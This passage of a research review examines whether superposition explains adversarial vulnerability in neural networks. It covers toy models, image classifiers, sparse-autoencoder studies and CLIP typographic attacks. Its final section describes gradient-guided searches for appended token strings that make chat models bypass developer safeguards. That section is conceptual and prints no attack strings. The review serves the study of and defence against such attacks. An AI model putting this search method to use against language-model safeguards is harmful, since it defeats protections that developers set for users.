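The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain vulnerability, however. Many robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped unexpectedly when the models used antipodal superposition, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this dip, but the ReLU may be part of the reason. In an antipodal pair, raising one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, where the ReLU removes the false signal.

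*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarial training made the same kind of toy model drop more features than ordinary training did. The features that remained tended to be close to the antipodal arrangement, although the paper doesn't explain why either. Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, even where ordinary training dropped none.

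Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design makes this result rather likely. The attack could be up to about 10% as long as an average input, or roughly 1 when features are active a tenth of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it, and the model loses very little by ignoring it. The experiment supports the idea that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, but it doesn't show that the fragile features in photographs are simply faint ones.

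Adversarial training also does not always reduce superposition outside these toy models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimates superposition from SAE activations, found that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

### The best perturbation depends on the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation an attacker should choose in a simple classifier. An encoder turns the input x into an activation h = Wₑx, and the score of each class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads evidence for that class. An attacker wants class k to overtake class j. A perturbation δ changes the lead of k over j by

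(w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ = δ·g, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a fixed length ε, the dot product δ·g is largest when δ points along g. The best perturbation is therefore

δ* = εg / ‖g‖

If input i has encoder direction vᵢ, its share of the perturbation is proportional to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j). The attacker should raise an input whose direction overlaps more with w_k than with w_j, and lower one whose direction overlaps more with w_j, regardless of what the input means.

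Two models, each with three classes in a plane, show how much the perturbation depends on the arrangement of the class directions. Suppose each class has one input, and the encoder maps that input to the same direction the classifier uses to score the class. In both models, class 1 has direction w₁ = (1, 0) and class 2 has direction w₂ = (0, 1). The attacker wants class 2 to score higher than class 1, so the relevant difference is w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1).

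In Model A, class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, whose dot product with (−1, 1) is 0. Raising the class 3 input adds the same amount to the class 1 and class 2 scores, so it doesn't help class 2 overtake class 1. The best perturbation therefore leaves the class 3 input unchanged and is proportional to (−1, 1, 0).

In Model B, class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2, and the dot product is −√2. Lowering the class 3 input removes false evidence for class 1 and adds false evidence for class 2. The best perturbation is now proportional to (−1, 1, −1.41), so it changes the class 3 input most, though that input belongs to neither class 1 nor class 2. A perturbation of the same length also changes the lead by 41% more than in Model A.

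The two models have the same number of dimensions and use the same plane, so we couldn't distinguish them only by how far each compresses its information. This fits Gorton and Lewis's observation that models with similar amounts of superposition can differ in robustness.

As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the formula doesn't prove that superposition causes the vulnerability. It also gives a best perturbation for perpendicular directions, which lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2. That perturbation counts as an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same.

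### Experiments with a known correct answer

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could check this. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. After any perturbation, they could find the correct class by adding up the inputs again. They counted an attack as successful only if the network changed its answer and the correct class stayed the same.

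They trained networks with fewer dimensions than classes and attacked them with PGD. The average cosine between the perturbations PGD found and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. Adding a ReLU left the match just as close. An attack that estimates the gradient from small test changes also came fairly close, with cosines of 0.79 to 0.86 in the two larger networks. An attack that uses only the network's scores, without estimating a gradient, reached 0.55 in the largest network.

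The match with PGD is less informative than it sounds, because in a linear network PGD should find nearly the same direction with or without superposition. The best perturbation in such a network is the gradient of the lead, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The experiments where Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlaps are more informative.

A network with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any of the sizes tested. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. In networks trained to keep one class perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

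Removing the compression also gives a network more capacity per class, which could make it more robust for other reasons. To separate the two, they varied the number of classes per dimension in networks of two sizes and measured accuracy under attack:

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
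| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row, where the number of dimensions is fixed and only the crowding changes. The larger network usually does better at the same level of crowding, so capacity matters too.

Attacks can also transfer between networks because their features overlap in the same way. Rotating all the feature directions in a network together doesn't change the dot products between them, so the best perturbation stays the same. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbation, even if their weights look different.

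Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs of certain pairs of classes were active together, 33% transferred. When the researchers placed the classes in a circle, with neighbouring classes often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

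Transfer rose from rare to almost certain across the three conditions, even though the inputs provided evidence for the same classes in all of them. This is a reason to treat transfer between image networks as weak evidence that a perturbation contains a meaningful pattern.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To see whether real image classifiers behave this way, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a layer with only a few dimensions just before the class scores. Narrowing this layer forces the class directions to overlap more.

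For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one number per class, leaving out the source and target classes because any successful attack has to affect them. The first list is how far the perturbation pushes each class score, estimated from the gradient at the original image. The second is how much each class direction overlaps with the target direction minus the source direction. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

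The table below shows the results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255. The overlap column gives the average absolute cosine between class directions. The common corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects.

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation between the lists | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with common corruptions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
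| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other types of network showed the same trend. One of them, ResNet-50, was at least 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 even with two dimensions, so poor classification doesn't fully explain the trend.

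A bottleneck can also arise without anyone inserting one. Weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small, tends to make a network use fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the lists. The change in a class score is approximately the dot product of the class direction with the movement of the last activation. If the activation moves straight from the source direction towards the target direction, the two lists are identical up to scale. In a two-dimensional layer, the activation has few other ways to move. The experiment therefore shows that the side effects of an attack follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps made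 the attack possible.

Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by about 80%, but accuracy under attack, shown in the last column, hardly changed. As a share of the images classified correctly without an attack, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues compare this column with the one for common corruptions, where accuracy rises along with ordinary accuracy, and conclude that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. That seems right, but the same numbers are also evidence that overlap between the final class directions isn't the main reason these networks are vulnerable. The main cause could still be overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't measure. The attack may also have been too strong to reveal a difference.

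Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with plenty of capacity that weakness may not be superposition. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole body of work that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

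### Why a sum of meaningful patterns could look like noise

According to Gorton and Lewis, a perturbation looks like noise because it changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Each feature corresponds to a pattern in the image, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of texture. You might recognise any one of these patterns alone at full strength, but hundreds of them superimposed, each too faint to see, would probably look random. An attacker can also repeat this at every layer, using the false signals from one layer to create more in the next.

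The toy experiments can't test this part of the account, because their inputs are lists of features, which have no visual appearance. The experiments show that the best perturbation has many unrelated components, but we can only infer that this is why perturbations of photographs look like noise.

The account also allows a perturbation to contain real evidence. In Model B, half of the squared length of the best perturbation goes to the inputs of classes 1 and 2, and the other half to class 3. A new network trained on such perturbations could learn something true about classes 1 and 2 from the first half. Overlap is therefore compatible with the finding that networks can learn real classes from perturbations alone.

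### The same vector can fit both descriptions

The following example is invented for this report. Suppose a layer has a direction for "ostrich" and directions for 500 other things, such as brick walls and bicycle wheels. Each of the 500 has a cosine of 0.05 with "ostrich", and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. An attacker adds 0.1 times each of the 500 directions to the layer's activation, without adding the "ostrich" direction itself.

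Each nudge adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the "ostrich" reading, so together they add 2.5. If the attacker had chosen each nudge's sign at random, the typical change would have been only about 0.11.

Now consider the sum of the nudges as a single vector. It extends 2.5 along the "ostrich" direction. The remaining parts are perpendicular to one another, so together they have a length of about 0.1 × √500, or 2.23. The whole vector has a length of

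√(2.5² + 2.23²) ≈ 3.35

and its cosine with "ostrich" is 2.5/3.35, or about 0.75. Its cosine with each of the 500 directions that the attacker actually changed is only about 0.07. That is roughly what the best match among 65,536 random directions would reach by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

A researcher who compared this vector with a dictionary of directions would find that "ostrich" matched far better than anything else. They could reasonably describe the perturbation as pointing along one meaningful direction, though it also consists of 500 small changes to unrelated features. The "ostrich" reading rises by 2.5 in either case, so the later layers can't use it to distinguish the two.

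To tell the accounts apart, we have to look at the earlier layers that produced the vector. If the perturbation contains real evidence for an ostrich, related features, such as feathers or a long neck, should become more active in those layers. If it works through interference, many features that have little to do with ostriches should each change slightly.

We could then restore the earlier features to their original values and measure how far the "ostrich" reading falls. If the rise comes from real evidence, restoring a few features should remove most of it. In the example, restoring any one of the 500 features lowers the reading by only 0.005, and halving the rise would require restoring half of them. This test needs a reliable list of the features in the earlier layers. If the list leaves out the small changes, interference will look like a direct change to "ostrich".

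### Linearity, boundary shape, geometry and training

Some adversarial examples arise without superposition. The linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s computes a single score, so it has no learned features that could overlap, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time with a perturbation that looked like noise. This case best fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny changes to the input add up.

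Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, make the linear case more precise. They study inputs made from d features, of which only about k are active at a time, with a label that depends on all d features. Ignoring constant factors, a perturbation of length 1/√d can fool any linear classifier, because the classifier has to add up every feature, including those that should be zero. A classifier that ignores weak signals can withstand perturbations of length approaching 1/√k. With a million features and 100 active at a time, these lengths are 0.001 and 0.1.

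Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks work, and argue that overlaps between features determine which directions the network is sensitive to. In a network with several classes and a bottleneck, the two explanations are compatible, and the second is more detailed.

Other explanations start from the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others, cited by Stevinson and colleagues, found that the boundary is nearly flat close to natural images, so the smallest successful perturbation is almost perpendicular to it. The superposition account can explain the direction of such a boundary, because in Stevinson and colleagues' classifier the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between the class directions. But it doesn't explain Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, which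 had one obvious feature to learn and no others for it to interfere with. The network in that experiment became fragile only as its boundary bent to fit wrong labels.

The geometric explanation has its strongest recent support in the work of Salvatore and colleagues, who found that the images a network confidently assigns to one class vary in nearly every dimension of image space. To show why this matters, they calculated how far a random image is from a randomly placed ellipsoid, a stretched ball that stands in for the class. If image space has D dimensions and the ellipsoid has d, the expected squared distance is about

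(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term says that every dimension missing from the ellipsoid adds 1/6, which is the average squared difference between two random pixel values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a very thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every dimension.

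Real networks followed the same trend. The squared distance from random noise to a class was about 600 in the networks whose classes had the fewest dimensions, and close to zero in those whose classes had the most. Even in the most robust networks, the classes had about 250 dimensions.

This gives a general reason for every image to be close to every class, whatever features the network uses. But the calculation doesn't explain perturbations as small as those that work in practice. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.7. The geometry also doesn't predict which perturbation will succeed, whereas the overlaps in the toy models do. The geometry may also be a consequence of the other mechanisms. For example, the simple classifier for 3s and 7s assigns everything on one side of a flat boundary to "7", and that region also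 extends in every dimension.

The clearest evidence that superposition isn't necessary is a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li. They analysed a network with one hidden layer. Its training inputs had as many dimensions as features, and the feature directions were all perpendicular. After ordinary training, the network classified almost all new inputs correctly, but a small perturbation could fool it on almost all of them, even with unlimited training data.

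Training was the cause, because each step of gradient descent adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, which here is a mixture of all the features. Many neurons end up with a large weight on one feature and tiny weights on nearly all the others. The tiny weights hardly matter on a natural input, where few features are active, but an attacker can change every feature slightly at once. Adversarial training removes most of this mixture and leaves the main feature in place. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with two deeper networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, the weights of most neurons also kept nearly the same direction after adversarial training.

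A neuron with such a mixture responds to features in the pattern (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), as a reading does in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Those responses alone don't show whether a shortage of dimensions or the training process produced them. Adding dimensions could distinguish the two causes. Enough extra dimensions removed the interference completely in the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, but the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed was fragile even though it had more neurons than features.

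## What do sparse autoencoders show when an image network is attacked?

SAEs show that a pixel attack can activate many extra dictionary directions, mostly in a network's last layers, and that the attack still works after an SAE has reconstructed the activation. Researchers haven't yet shown that these directions are related to the wrong answer. So far, they have traced attacks to interpretable directions only when people can see the attack, such as a word written across a photograph.

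### How many directions an attack activates

If an attack works through interference, it should activate more features than an ordinary image does. Gorton and Lewis checked this in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its four main stages and measured L0, the number of active dictionary directions, on 100,000 images per condition:

| Layer | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
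|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled L0 in the last stage, while FGSM barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD's many steps make it better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. The pattern across layers fits this explanation. FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum allowed and activates more extra directions than PGD at the first layer, but its effect fades with depth while PGD's grows. L0 in the last stage therefore seems to depend more on how well the attack works than on how much it changes the pixels.

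In Gorton and Lewis's table, the FGSM increase falls from 29% in stage 1 to 3% in stage 3, although they describe it as roughly steady through the third stage. The figures above come from the corrected version of September 2025, in which they fixed a plotting bug that had exaggerated the gap between ordinary and attacked images in their chart.

The description of the network contains another error. Gorton and Lewis say that the four stages produce 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers at each image position, but those are the widths of ResNet-50, a larger network. The widths of ResNet18 are 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 as its final width. So either the widths or the name ResNet18 must be wrong. This affects how to interpret the rise in L0 from 126 to 351, because an SAE that uses 351 directions is still fairly sparse if it describes 2,048 numbers but hardly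 sparse if it describes 512.

An attack could also raise L0 without adding features, by lengthening the activation. The TopK rule fixes L0 in advance, so these counts must come from the other SAEs that Gorton and Lewis trained, in which a direction becomes active once its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a direction's reading is 0.6, doubling the activation's length raises the reading to 1.2, and the direction counts as active even though the mix of features is the same. PGD could easily lengthen the last activation, because each class score is a dot product with it and PGD keeps pushing the scores apart. Researchers could test this by rescaling each attacked activation to its original length before counting. They could also compare the attacks with random noise, which Gorton and Lewis did not do.

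### Does the attack survive reconstruction?

Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in a preliminary study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They collected 10,000 pairs, each with a photograph that CLIP classified correctly and a perturbed version that fooled it, with the perturbation limited to an L∞ norm of 0.02. They analysed the activations, which have 768 numbers each, using openly available SAEs with 49,152 directions.

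An SAE trained on ordinary photographs might treat an attack as reconstruction error and discard it. To check, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the network continue from there. The table gives the share of images that CLIP then classified correctly:

| Input | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
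| Ordinary | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

In layers 2, 5 and 8, the SAE's reconstruction preserved almost every right answer on ordinary images but restored at most 2% on attacked ones. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. If so, its effect survives in a sum of dictionary directions, and it makes sense to look for an explanation in those directions.

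In layer 11, the last one, 11% of the attacked images went back to the right label. With 1,000 classes, a random disturbance would hardly ever produce the right label by luck, so these activations must still have contained evidence for the original class. But the SAE also spoiled 14% of the ordinary images at this layer, which makes it a poor defence. (In language models, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an inserted SAE makes effective adversarial suffixes harder to find.)

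We can't be sure what the results for the early layers show. CLIP's image encoder has one position for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it reads the final answer. Stevinson and colleagues describe SAEs for both kinds of position but don't make clear which they used in this test. If they rebuilt only the CLS token, the patches would have carried the attack past the SAE, and only the result for layer 11 would be very informative.

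Even if the SAEs rebuilt every position and the attack still worked, that wouldn't mean a few directions explain it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active directions at each patch for SAEs of the same size, trained on the same type of CLIP model. SAEs for GPT-2, a small language model, average 20 to 50 per token. With several hundred directions, an SAE could rebuild many vectors of 768 numbers fairly well, whether or not the directions correspond to anything in the image.

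### What do the changed directions mean?

Stevinson and colleagues also compared the directions active on each ordinary image with those active on its attacked and noisy versions. One of their measures was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of directions active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. If two images each activate 100 directions and share 60 of them, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

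They published these comparisons as histograms and didn't name any of the directions, so we can't tell whether an attack that makes CLIP label an image as an ostrich activates directions for feathers and long necks or for unrelated things. They also didn't restore the changed directions to their original values to test whether that brought back the right answer. We also can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the rebuilt activation led to the same wrong label as the original attack or to a different one.

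A low overlap could also be due mostly to unstable SAE directions rather than the attack. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) found that some SAE directions in CLIP respond consistently when the image shifts slightly, while others change unpredictably. Comparing the attack with random noise helps separate this instability from the attack's effect. But the noise in Stevinson and colleagues' study changed CLIP's answer on only 2% of the images, so it probably moved the activations much less than the attack did. A fairer control would use noise strong enough to move the activations as far as the attack does.

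Ordinary differences between images can be described with very few SAE directions. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 directions on the language model's activations, using both images and text. They then subtracted the average activation for one ImageNet class from the average for another. Adding the resulting vector to an image's activations made the model describe something closer to the second class. The vector kept most of its effect when they rebuilt it from only 20 SAE directions.

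Researchers could rebuild the change caused by a pixel attack in the same way, and count how many directions the rebuilt change needs to still fool the model. Comparing the result with ordinary differences would need some care, because averaging over many images cancels out whatever is peculiar to any one of them, while an attack on a single image keeps that image's peculiarities.

Another approach is to choose the feature names in advance. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained part of an SAE to score concepts such as "beard" and "eyes" and locate them in the image. The rest of the SAE learns whatever else is needed to rebuild the activation. They tested whether the concept scores could help detect images altered with FGSM, and how stable the scores were under adversarial perturbations.

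This gives each change in a score a readable name, but the SAE can only report concepts from the list. A false "beard" score also doesn't show that the network itself uses a beard feature. The part of the SAE that computes the score is another trained classifier, and the perturbation may have fooled it separately. No study published by early December 2026 seems to have listed the directions that faint pixel attacks change in an image classifier, labelled them, and tested which ones cause the mistake.

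### Attacks that people can read

Researchers have done most of this for a word written on a photograph. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tiger". Because CLIP learned from images paired with text, writing "tiger" on a picture of something else can often fool it. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

To find the directions responsible, Joseph and colleagues added words to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They selected every direction in CLIP's last layer whose average activation was at least 1 higher on the altered photographs. They then added any direction with a cosine similarity above 0.2 to one already selected. This gave 495 of the 49,152 directions, or about 1%. The images that activated such directions most strongly contained writing, so a person could see what the images had in common.

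Joseph and colleagues then set all 495 to zero and measured CLIP's accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks. The image counts come from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which uses the same sets:

| Test set | Images | No defence | 495 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 66% | 72% |
| Disentangling | 171 | 54% | 79% |
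| PAINT | 110 | 63% | 67% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The method increased the number of correctly classified images by about 43 out of 171 on Disentangling, but by only about four on PAINT. Combining it with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that adds a learned token before each class name, raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix alone.

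Some of the 495 directions may have little to do with writing, because a cosine threshold of 0.2 is not very strict. Among 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, and real directions usually overlap more than random ones.

Methods other than SAEs can also find what a typographic attack uses. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that switches off the attention heads that carry information about writing in the image to the CLS token. These heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. The 2026 work on typographic circuits uses a sparse transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the output of one part of the network from that part's input.

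These results show that SAEs can find the features behind an attack, at least when the attack works through a property, such as writing, that the network represents for good reason. Typographic attacks activate the writing features strongly. But they add a visible word rather than a small perturbation, so their success doesn't tell us whether faint pixel changes also follow interpretable directions.

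Joseph and colleagues could also average over many photographs because all their attacks had something in common. Ordinary pixel attacks differ from one image to the next, so averaging them might cancel most of the changes. A researcher could instead attack thousands of photographs towards the same class, such as "ostrich", and apply the same selection method. The labels of the directions that consistently rose would help show whether the attack adds real evidence or relies on interference.

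An adversarial patch falls between the two cases. It is a visible pattern that an attacker designs by optimisation and places in a scene. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) studies a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, and describes an SAE feature that is active when such a patch is present. The paper's defence suppresses this feature only when a separate detector reports an attack, since suppressing it all the time could harm normal behaviour. The feature can be clearly labelled as marking the presence of a patch, but that label doesn't explain how the patch changes what the robot does.

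### Are robust networks easier to rebuild?

SAEs can also show how adversarial training changes a network. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on an ordinary ResNet18 and on versions trained to resist L2 attacks of size 1, 3 or 5. The SAEs used the TopK rule with 8, 16 or 32 active directions. For each number of active directions, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately when the network was more robust.

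Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on each image. The SAE is also more likely to wrongly represent one feature as a mixture of others. They standardised each network's activations first, so a difference in scale shouldn't explain the result, and they couldn't think of any other change that would make the SAE more accurate.

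However, a robust network's activations could be easier to rebuild because the network represents less. Adversarial training discourages fragile features, so it could easily have this effect. Suppose one network has 200 features in 100 dimensions, another has 100 features in 50 dimensions, and each image activates a tenth of the features. The features are equally crowded in both networks, but an SAE with eight active directions must rebuild 20 active features in the first and only 10 in the second, so it will usually do better on the second. If principal component analysis, which ignores sparsity, also rebuilt the robust activations better, that would point to fewer dimensions as the cause.

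It would help to see which features disappear, but an SAE trained on one network may not fit another, even one that started as a copy. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on CLIP and then continued training CLIP on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The SAE failed to explain 22% of the variation in the original model's activations and 128% in the new model's, which is worse than always predicting zero. Only 19% of the original features were still active.

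Morelli and colleagues then used the SAE to guide the additional training, by penalising features that had not been active on the same image in the original model. The new model kept 78% of the features, compared with 67% when they only penalised the size of the change. Its average accuracy on sketches, unusual photographs and other natural variations was 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for the simpler penalty. So the SAE made the changes easier to follow but hardly improved robustness. Morelli and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks.

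### Adversarial training can also increase the number of features

Leonard Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to test the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they first add up how strongly each SAE direction is active over the whole dataset. They then divide by the total for all directions, which gives direction i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

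F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread. If four directions have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the features must share dimensions. In toy models where the researchers could calculate F directly from the weights, the SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct values.

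They then applied adversarial training to networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. F as much as doubled with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten, mostly in early layers. It also tended to fall more for clothing than for digits, although both datasets have ten classes, so the difficulty of the images seems to matter too. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes.

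In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to 50% in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the last ones. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the increase disappeared. They conclude that adversarial training adds features that help resist attacks if the network has spare capacity, and removes features if it doesn't. Some of their results don't fit this explanation. For example, some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three.

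### Do the two results conflict?

Both results may be right, because they measure different things. How well an SAE reconstructs activations with a fixed number of directions depends mainly on how many features are active on each image, while F depends on how many the network uses across the whole dataset. Suppose an ordinary network uses 100 features equally often, with 20 active on each image, and a robust one uses 400 equally often, with five active on each image. F is higher for the robust network (400 rather than 100), but an SAE with eight active directions will reconstruct that network's activations more easily.

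The tasks also differ in difficulty. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so ImageNet is much harder for a network of the same size. If the trend that Bereska and colleagues found continues, adversarial training should reduce features on ImageNet, as Gorton and Lewis inferred. But Bereska and colleagues found that trend on tasks with at most ten classes. The size of Gorton and Lewis's network is also uncertain. If it had the widths they state, each stage was four times as wide as in ResNet18, and the extra capacity should raise F.

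An increase in F doesn't always mean more superposition either. If F rises from 100 to 400 in a layer with 512 neurons, every feature could still have its own dimension. F also doesn't measure how the features overlap, and in the toy classifiers that overlap determined which attacks worked. A network could therefore add features and still become more robust, if the new arrangement gave an attacker fewer useful overlaps.

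I think the findings of Bereska and colleagues count strongly against the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but only weakly against the claim that superposition helps cause adversarial vulnerability. In the abstract, they say their findings contradict both claims, but in the discussion they are more careful and leave the causal question open.

The results for the last layers are harder to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD activated the most extra directions there. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added features to those layers, though we might expect it to remove features there first if the extra directions reflect interference. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers are easier to exploit because they process simple visual patterns. If so, the extra directions in the last layers could result from interference that began much earlier. Measuring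 both F and the reconstruction error layer by layer in the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the tasks.

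## What changes when the input is a sequence of tokens?

An attacker who can only type can't make very small changes to the input, because every edit swaps, adds or removes at least one whole token. A reader can see the edit, and it changes the model's first activations by a large amount. Automated searches still find strings that control a model's output, and many of these strings look like gibberish. Much of this gibberish contains readable words related to the output, but researchers have mostly shown this for strings meant to imitate an ordinary prompt, rather than strings meant to cause a mistake.

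### No small steps

An image attacker can raise a pixel value slightly, for example from 0.500 to 0.504, but an attacker typing a prompt can only choose from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 token embeddings, each a separate point in 4,096 dimensions, and a typed prompt can't use any value in between.

Replacing one token with another changes its embedding by a large amount. The distance between two embeddings of equal length is 63% of that length if their cosine similarity is 0.8, and 141% if they are perpendicular. By comparison, an attack of L2 length 0.5 changes a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by about 2% of the image's L2 length.

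A limit on the size of δ therefore makes little sense for text. One alternative is to limit the number of changes and check that people still understand the text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this with a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. Changing at most 10% of the characters made it mislabel more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy at sorting the same kind of stories was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

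Whole words are harder to change without changing the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews and allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, among other conditions. One or two such swaps fooled the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. In one very negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" was enough to fool it.

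Attacks on chat models usually drop the requirement that the change go unnoticed. The attacker appends a string that anyone can see, and the attack succeeds if the model behaves in a way its developers tried to prevent. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the attacker can choose from 128,000²⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁰².

### How gradients guide the search

Nobody can try 10¹⁰² strings, but the gradient shows which swaps are worth trying. Swapping token a for token b moves the embedding at that position by e_b − e_a, where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. The loss then changes by roughly

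(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that position. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position, which for 20 tokens is about 2.6 million swaps. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is unreliable over such a large jump, so search methods usually run the model on the promising candidates before choosing one.

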